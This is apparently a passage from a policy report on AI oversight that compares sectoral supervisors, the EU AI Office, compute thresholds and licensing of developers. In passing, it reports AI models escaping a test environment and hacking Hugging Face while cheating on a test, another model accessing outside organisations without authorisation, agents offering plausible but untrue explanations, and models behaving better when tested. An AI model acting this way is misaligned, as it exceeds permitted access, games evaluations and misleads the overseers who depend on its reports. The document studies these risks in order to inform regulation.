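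AI agents make this worse. Suppose the bank lets its assistant negotiate with borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. The bank sets the goal of recovering the money, but the assistant chooses how to do it. It might learn that anxious customers pay sooner when contacted repeatedly and start targeting them, even though nobody at the bank chose that tactic.

Reed and colleagues argue that an agent like this undermines the assumptions behind ordinary supervision. Supervisors expect a firm to foresee the risks of its own activities and put controls in place, but the bank may not have foreseen the tactic. They also expect people to make the decisions, and can judge a debt collector's conduct against that of other debt collectors. When something goes wrong, they expect an explanation. An AI agent will give the bank a plausible explanation if asked, but it may not be the real reason for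 what the agent did. One bad decision may therefore reveal little about what the agent will do next.

One reply is that the FCA doesn't need to know why the assistant harassed people. It can judge the result and hold the bank responsible, as the Dutch regulator did with the tax authority. This would give the bank a strong reason not to use agents it can't control. Reed and colleagues object that such rules are less strict than they look. Regulators publish guidance and ask firms to set up sensible controls, then find it hard to severely punish a firm that followed the guidance and set up the controls but still had an isolated failure. In practice, the duty becomes closer to due diligence. Their argument is based on legal rules and a few cases, not on measures of supervisors' results, so they explain how supervision could fail but not how often it does.

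A supervisor can see across the industry, which partly makes up for what individual firms can't see. If ten banks use the same model and all begin to reject self-employed applicants, the FCA could spot the pattern even though each bank sees only its own decisions. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models might also trade in similar ways and cause sudden market movements. The Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests for such AI-related shocks. To detect such problems quickly, the FCA would need live data from many firms. Its Mills Review (2026) recommended that it develop AI agents to help with supervision.

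None of this helps with dangers unrelated to banking, such as a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. Among them are the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of controls on how companies train their models and use them in-house. Better supervision of banks, hospitals and employers would not close any of these gaps.

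### Giving supervisors more power

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, proposed in 2023 to strengthen existing agencies rather than replace them. Under his plan, Congress would let agencies demand the data, code and documents they need to investigate an algorithm and write rules, within their existing fields, for the algorithms that most affect people's lives. Agencies could also draw on a central pool of technical experts instead of each hiring a full team.

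This addresses the complaint about skills better than the complaint about gaps. A small agency could borrow an engineer for a month and force a company to hand over its test results. But an agency can't use a new power over a chatbot if chatbots are outside its field, and it gains nothing by ordering the user of a system to produce training records that the user doesn't hold.

Britain already has parts of such a system. Malcolm said that the ICO was gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, shares what it learns with Ofcom. The institute works with developers but, according to the November committee report, has no legal right to access their models.

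Supervisors can also reach AI suppliers through the firms they regulate. The FCA requires a bank that outsources important work to make sure that the supplier will cooperate with the regulator and give it access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues note that such rules led technology suppliers to offer special contracts for financial firms. They expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making similar promises, because nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do.

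Since 2025 the UK has also been able to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must assess its resilience every year and rehearse for incidents. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, expected major AI providers to be candidates. They also suggested that the providers themselves might have to analyse risks to the whole system, because regulators may lack the expertise. That would be efficient, but the FCA would be relying on the companies it was trying to check.

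The regime is also about keeping services running. It could help if a popular model failed and took down several banks' systems, but it would do little for a borrower whom a reliable model had treated unfairly. And if every industry and country extended its rules to the same few AI companies, those companies could face dozens of overlapping demands.

### British policy in late 2026

The government still favours existing regulators, though with less confidence than in 2023. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 20 November the government emphasised the role of specialist regulators in its response to the human rights committee. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international agreement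 on AI safeguards should come before national legislation. He hopes to secure an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there is no timetable for an AI bill.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing of AI systems before release, as EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reports. He argued that Britain depends on advanced systems built in the United States and shouldn't make them harder to obtain.

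Yet the government has also asked for powers that go well beyond supervising how AI is used. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Officials could then examine a company before any British bank or hospital had used its model. They would need staff able to test the model, and no sectoral supervisor has testing models as its main job.

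## If models are regulated, is a dedicated AI agency needed?

A bank's loan assistant, a hospital's note-taking software and a criminal's hacking tool can all run on the same general-purpose model. If the banking and health supervisors each tested that model, they would repeat much of each other's work, and neither would have much reason to check how well it finds software vulnerabilities. A law that regulates models therefore needs somebody to examine the model itself. Whether that has to be a dedicated AI agency depends on what the examination involves.

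### What a regulator of models has to do

The regulator first has to know which models the law covers, and most lawmakers have used a threshold of training compute to define them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is easy to measure and that developers can estimate it before training begins. They usually can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a threshold can stop matching the risk that lawmakers meant to address.

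The regulator then has to judge evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out what a model can do. Suppose a model can complete a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A developer that runs the test 10 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and could honestly report that the model failed. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.6%. A regulator that reads only the result would miss this problem, so it needs staff who will ask how many attempts the developer made, what tools the model had and whether safety filters were blocking its answers.

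To examine models before release, a regulator also needs access to them, computers to run tests on, and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. Staff who run weapons-related tests may need security clearance.

One body could do these jobs for every industry, but it doesn't have to be a separate agency.

### The EU AI Office

The EU has given these jobs to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission (Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*).

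The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission must decide whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Legal Considerations* lists some of the criteria for doing so, such as the size of the model and its training data, its test results and its number of users.

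Providers of models with systemic risk must test those models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties. Lawfare contrasts this with EU data protection law, where authorities in 27 countries share enforcement and some have had too few staff or applied the rules inconsistently.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, and may request access through a software interface or to the source code. It can then require the provider to fix a problem or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

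A scientific panel of 60 independent experts partly makes up for the office's limited staff. The panel can warn the Commission about a risky model, which may lead the Commission to designate or evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the office's enforcement powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

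Unlike a drug regulator, the AI Office does not approve models before release. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to send it a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, but they don't have to wait for a reply. Signatories include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lawfare reports that companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

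### The first four months of enforcement

The office could begin enforcing the rules for models on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

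高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post. A Commission official said the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

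The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before EU authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had contacted more than 30 providers, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The unit has 36 people, or about one per provider.

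On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that these concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. A body with no legal powers could only have accepted those documents or asked the companies to volunteer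 more.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that model duties generally apply once a company places a model on the market, while the OpenAI models were in a test environment. The Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, but a safety test may not qualify. The office might therefore have the right staff and powers but still be unable to act, because what the Act regulates is too narrow.

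It is too early to judge the office by its fines. Lawfare points out that when the Commission began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The platform team also had more staff than the office and had experience enforcing competition law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, also gave the AI Office more work. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law's main change concerned systems, and it left the Commission's sole power over models intact.

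The original Act already let the office supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model. The Omnibus makes the office the only supervisor of such systems, and includes cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert, the new powers start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the enforcement powers over models.

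The final text published by the European Union leaves several kinds of AI system to national authorities, even if one company made both the model and the system. These include AI in products covered by EU safety law, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

| | General-purpose models | Systems built by the model's own developer |
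|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The Commission, through the AI Office | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| How it investigates | Requests for documents, and evaluations through an interface or the source code | Requests for documents, orders to give access, and inspections of premises |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall | Withdrawal or recall |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same for most violations, but 7% or €35 million for banned practices |

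During an inspection, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. They can only inspect premises in the EU, so they could search a company's Dublin office but not its San Francisco headquarters. The regulator can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate, and can make a company's promises legally binding.

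Who supervises the bank's loan assistant now depends on who built it. If the bank builds it on an AI company's model, the bank is the provider and answers to national authorities. If the AI company builds and sells the finished assistant, the company answers to the AI Office, while the bank, as the user, still answers to national authorities. The law regulates a loan assistant in both cases, with much the same duties, so what the law regulates can't alone explain why the supervisor differs.

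That arrangement will matter more from December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring begin. Until then, the office's work on systems mostly concerns banned practices and transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The Omnibus says the office should have adequate resources but doesn't specify a budget or staffing level.

### Who keeps the threshold up to date?

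A compute threshold needs updating because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. A level that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and soon less than even the EU's threshold. To keep covering models of that ability, the regulator would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year.

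This has begun to affect real thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer that has trained one model above that amount remains a frontier developer and must follow its safety plan. But if the statute counts compute as Kaplan does, the developer wouldn't have to publish SB 53's release report for a new model below the threshold, even if that model were the most capable in the world. Models just under 10^26 would still exceed the EU's threshold.

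Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on them could misjudge which models the law covers, so it needs the power to ask developers for the real figures.

The threshold may need to go up if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. As computing power gets cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs, a fixed number can eventually cover too many models. Two versions of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, addressed the opposite problems of covering too few models and covering too many. *Legal Considerations* explains that the May 2024 version also covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if they were likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded models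 that were cheap to train. Somebody has to decide which problem matters more before changing the number.

In the EU, the Commission can revise the threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the minimum cost. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

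A US federal agency would face more obstacles. It would normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Agencies can sometimes skip steps. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived a 30-day waiting period for a rule on AI chip exports.

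Courts might also reject the agency's definition. Until 2024, US courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, but the court deferred to the department. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended that deference, so a court would now be more likely to decide for itself what "small" meant. A court could likewise decide for itself what "frontier model" means in an AI law.

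Congress could avoid much of this by explicitly telling an agency to define the term. But if it let the agency change only the number of operations, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure. US export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. The government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed and repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers improved. Eventually speed became a poor measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

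Revising a threshold takes expertise, but probably not a whole agency. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a law could instead define frontier models as those that nobody yet understands well. US chemicals law takes a similar approach, in which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and anything not on it counts as new. Models would leave the frontier category once the regulator was familiar with their capabilities and risks. Studying them would be far more work than revising a threshold, and the regulator would need a permanent staff to do it.

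### The case for a dedicated agency

Proposals for an AI agency are older than ChatGPT. In a 2014 paper for Brookings, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would mainly advise other parts of government rather than make rules. In 2016, Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face stricter liability for any harm.

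Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposing an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would sort algorithms by complexity and danger, set standards for them, and require approval before anyone sold the riskiest ones. Tutt argued that complex algorithms raise the same problems in very different products, because their behaviour is hard to predict and explain. A single agency could learn about those problems once, so that each supervisor would not have to discover them separately.

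Tutt wrote before the first widely used general-purpose models, and many of his examples, such as self-driving cars, already had a regulator. His argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because what a regulator learns about one model may apply to every product built on it.

The idea of a dedicated AI agency became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that he would create one to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed at the same hearing. She wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI, and said that existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Their disagreement about institutions followed from a disagreement about what to regulate.

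Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also supported a new agency in an article for Brookings that year. He thought traditional regulation was too slow and rigid for AI, and wanted the agency to set standards according to risk and update them quickly. But a new agency wouldn't necessarily work faster. In the United States, it would have to follow the same rule-making procedures as existing agencies unless Congress exempted it.

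### Duplication, capture and the British alternative

A dedicated agency can duplicate what other regulators do. If it tests a model for bias and the banking supervisor then tests a loan assistant built on that model for bias, the AI company may have to answer similar questions twice. The EU reduces this overlap by leaving some systems to national authorities. The overlap would also be smaller if the agency only examined abilities that no sectoral supervisor covers, such as helping people make weapons.

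Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is harder to avoid. An agency for frontier models would constantly deal with the same few companies, hire from them and lose staff to them. Critics of Altman's proposal suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Sectoral supervisors can be captured too, but a bank regulator that favoured AI companies would probably hear complaints from the banks. An agency for models has no comparable industry to push back, although businesses that build on the models might. The AI Office has opened a channel for these businesses to report suspected violations, and another for whistleblowers.

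A government could instead build up expertise in a body that has no regulatory power, as Britain did when it set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute can't fine a company or stop a release, but it tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and develops better tests. In 2024 it worked with its US counterpart in the Commerce Department to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

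This lack of power has some advantages. Companies may share more with scientists who can't punish them, and the institute could start testing without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. It can also advise every supervisor without taking over their work.

But the institute depends on companies' consent, which is likely to matter most when it finds something they want to keep quiet. If it discovers a serious flaw, it can tell the developer and the government but can't require a fix. Britain could keep the institute as a testing body and give a regulator the power to act on its findings. That would avoid creating a single powerful agency, but the regulator would need enough expertise to defend those findings if a company challenged them in court.

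### AI agents and the limits of regulating models

Even a well-staffed regulator of models may have trouble with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act treats AI as a fixed artefact, assuming that regulators can identify the boundaries of a model or system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company has a clear role.

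They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. It also said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

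Someone who had tested the improved vending machine system only in Anthropic's offices might have concluded that it was ready to use, but it behaved differently with the customers at the newspaper. One vending machine is weak evidence about agents in general, and a fuller test with hostile customers might have caught the problem. Still, an agent may work for months in places no tester thought of, so a good result before release is weaker evidence about an agent than about a model that only answers questions.

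Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional checks are not enough and that regulators need ways to monitor agents in use and intervene when necessary. The AI Office has some of the powers this would take, since the Omnibus lets it order companies to explain their systems, give it access to them and keep relevant data. But continuous monitoring would take far more staff than sending questions to 30 companies, and the office would also need to know which agents to watch. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so many of the strictest duties may not apply to them.

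The split between the AI Office and national authorities adds another difficulty. Suppose a small Spanish company builds a shopping agent on an American company's model, and the agent starts spending customers' money without permission. The AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the agent. The fault could be in the model, the Spanish company's instructions, or the way the two work together. Until the cause is known, each authority could reasonably expect the other to act. The Omnibus requires them to cooperate. It also gives the AI Office four months to answer a national authority's request, but only for systems that the office itself supervises, so the deadline wouldn't apply to the shopping agent.

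## If developers are regulated, must they be licensed?

Regulating AI developers doesn't necessarily mean licensing them. California's SB 53 already imposes duties on large developers, and none of them needs a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply mainly to the large companies that develop it, partly because some risks come from the company rather than the model. Testing a model can show how well it writes hacking tools, for example, but not whether an employee is about to sell the developer's training methods to a foreign government.

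### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the properties of a model make poor triggers for regulation because progress can come from something the law doesn't measure. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It does better when it has more time to think, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together as one system, even if none would meet the threshold alone.

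Lawmakers could instead apply the law to companies whose models have a dangerous ability, such as skill at deceiving people. But researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, especially during training, when they may first appear. Companies would also have a reason not to look for these abilities if finding one brought them under the law. That would be a serious problem, because the public currently relies on developers to find out what their models can do.

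Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject uses as the main trigger for regulation. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the businesses that use it generally won't be able to tell, and they may be the ones it deceives. Lawmakers would also have to predict uses that don't exist yet. And rules on uses can cover far more people than lawmakers intend. Texas's failed HB 1709 defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. A tighter definition would have fixed this, so the example counts against HB 1709 more than against regulating uses in general.

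Some risks depend on the company as a whole. A thief who steals a secret algorithm could use it to train a powerful model without accessing any of the developer's models. An insider could sabotage the systems that keep the company's work safe, or managers could quietly abolish the committee meant to watch for sabotage. A developer might also use a model in-house to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the developer's trading strategy and staff.

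Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most capable model contains no secret information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model does. Testing each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

A law on models can cover some of these risks, as the EU AI Act does when it requires providers to protect their models from theft. But such a law might not protect an algorithm that a company stores separately, or require the company to vet its staff.

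### A $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing power. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. To find out which companies the law covered, a regulator would examine accounts and budgets, which government auditors already know how to do.

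They argue that this trigger would need fewer updates than one based on models, since the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. It would also spare start-ups. But spending is a proxy too. If training gets cheaper, a model that costs $3 billion today could soon cost less than $1 billion, and a company below the trigger could build it.

The choice of spending rests on a comparison between banks and drugs. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, and drug development methods change little from year to year. US law therefore regulates many financial firms according to characteristics such as their size, while its rules on medicines apply first to each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble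 banks, because they keep changing their systems while attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards.

The difference is a matter of degree. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspects factories and monitors drugs after approval.

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting in two, with each half spending $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking regulators, for example, ask whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden split would also be easy to notice.

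They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous developers that really are small. If there were only a few such firms, a second set of company rules might cover them. If there were many, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They still want separate rules for the biggest spenders, whose models would probably show new dangers first.

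A government could use the same $1 billion trigger with very different institutions. At a minimum, covered companies would disclose their riskiest activities, which would require little more than an office to receive the reports and an enforcer to punish companies that didn't file them. A stricter law might make each company appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or hire independent safety auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention would treat AI developers like nuclear power plants, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections, and security clearances for staff.

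### Four things called licensing

People use "licensing" for several kinds of permission, which ask very different things of the authority that grants them.

| Kind of licensing | What the authority decides | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a developer | Whether the company has supplied the required details | A register, and a way to find companies that haven't signed up |
| Licensing a company to operate | Whether the company is fit to develop frontier AI | People who can judge its managers, security and internal controls, and the power to suspend the licence |
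| Permitting a training run | Whether the company may train a particular model | People who can assess a plan before the model exists, and a way to detect unauthorised runs |
| Approving a release | Whether a particular model may go to customers | Access to the model, testers, secure computers, and a standard for what is safe enough |

Registration is the lightest option, because the authority doesn't have to judge whether any developer is safe. Even a small office could run a register of ten companies.

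A licence to operate fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument best, because it applies to the company and lets the authority examine security and in-house use. But revoking the licence may be too drastic. If thousands of businesses depend on a developer's models, shutting the developer down could hurt them all, so the authority would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on new training runs.

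The other two kinds of licensing bring back the problem of deciding where one model ends and another begins. Developers constantly retrain models and connect them to new software, and somebody has to decide which changes require a new application. Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure proposals avoid this problem. A developer would report on all its models at regular intervals, and between those reports whenever it made a decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

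The definition of a release also affects the licensing authority's workload. Suppose a country has 8 frontier developers, each of which starts two large training runs a year and updates its products every month. The authority would make 16 training decisions a year. If every update needed approval, it would also make 96 release decisions a year. If each release decision took ten people one month, the authority would need 80 full-time staff for those decisions alone. If only two major releases per developer needed approval each year, it would need about 13.

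The timing of the decision also matters. An authority that approves releases can test the finished model, but by then someone may have stolen it or the developer may have used it in-house for months. If the authority approves training instead, it can act earlier, but it has no model to test and must rely on the company's plans and on what earlier models did.

Some proposals resemble licensing but would not require developers to hold a licence. S. 2938, a Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced system unless it cooperated with an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer could comply even if its model did badly, because the bill's condition is cooperation. The FRONTIER Act, according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would license the outside bodies that assess the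 largest developers. A government can also stop a model that needed no licence to be deployed. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous.

### When approval works

Carpenter and Ezell study the kind of licensing the FDA uses for new drugs, which they call approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it.

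The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the regulator that will decide on its next drug.

For licensing to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product and the company that makes it. It also needs tests that measure the risks, a way to confirm that the company ran them, and a way to detect anyone who develops or sells the product without permission. All of this is easier in an industry with a manageable number of companies.

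Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule is the same for every patient, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. They know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and outside statisticians. Insurers generally won't pay for a drug that isn't on an approved list.

AI models are harder to identify because small modifications can change their risks. If a regulator receives a report that one version gave dangerous advice, it may not know whether the report applies to the next version.

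Testing is harder too, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that banks faced before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

Failed drugs mostly go unused, but thieves might steal the weights of an unreleased AI model. This suggests that a government might need to give permission before training as well as before release. The July 2026 incident also suggests this, since OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during a test.

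Unauthorised development is likely to be easier to detect. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the company supplying it might notice, even if the developer told nobody. Detection by suppliers would become less reliable if better algorithms allowed small groups to train powerful models cheaply.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's standards developed together with the science of drug testing, and AI testing may improve too. But a legislature that copied the FDA's veto now would give a regulator the power to block AI systems before it had reliable grounds for approving them.

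Licensing companies would avoid some of these problems, but it depends on detailed supervision. US regulators look at hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter, and in 2022 government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. An authority for ten AI developers would need a tiny fraction of that number. It would still need comparable reports from the companies, and Carpenter and Ezell found the companies' disclosures inconsistent and incomplete.

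### Capture, delay and established companies

A licensing authority would run the same risk of capture as a dedicated AI agency. It would have some protection because companies need its approval repeatedly, and it can make later approvals harder to get for a company that misleads it, but only if officials are willing to use that power. Drug trials have another safeguard, since the outside doctors and statisticians who work on them can see a bad result. AI developers do much of their testing themselves, so a licensing law could require outside testers to take part and publish what they safely can.

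Delay is the most obvious drawback of approval. Suppose a new model stays ahead of its rivals for six months. A 90-day review would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day review about a sixth. Customers would also wait, including security teams that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

A faster decision might not save much time. Carpenter and Ezell note that for drugs, most of the cost comes from the experiments the regulator requires rather than the decision. An AI regulator could reduce the delay by testing a model while the developer is still running its own tests. A deadline would limit the delay further if the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

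The regulator could also approve a model sooner and require more testing afterwards, but it would have to make sure the tests took place. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

A licence can also protect established companies from competition. An application costing $20 million would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's high threshold, however, would exempt the smaller company. A licence might also make little difference to how concentrated the industry is, because training frontier models is so expensive that few companies could compete anyway.

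Both replies get weaker if training becomes cheaper. More small companies could then compete at the frontier, and the law would have to either burden them or leave them unsupervised. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may partly depend on an industry having few companies. If so, a licensing authority might find competition inconvenient, and a government would be wise to make a different body responsible for protecting competition.

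### Holding back releases without a licensing law

The United States has no law that requires federal approval of new AI models. In 2026 the federal government influenced several releases anyway, using a voluntary scheme and its existing powers over exports.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose which partners get it early. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

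The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order also gives roles to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It has existing security bodies assess frontier models and does not create a dedicated AI agency. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement.

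The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public only that week. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant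 step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The department used an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter lets the government impose a licence requirement immediately, without first publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. The government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

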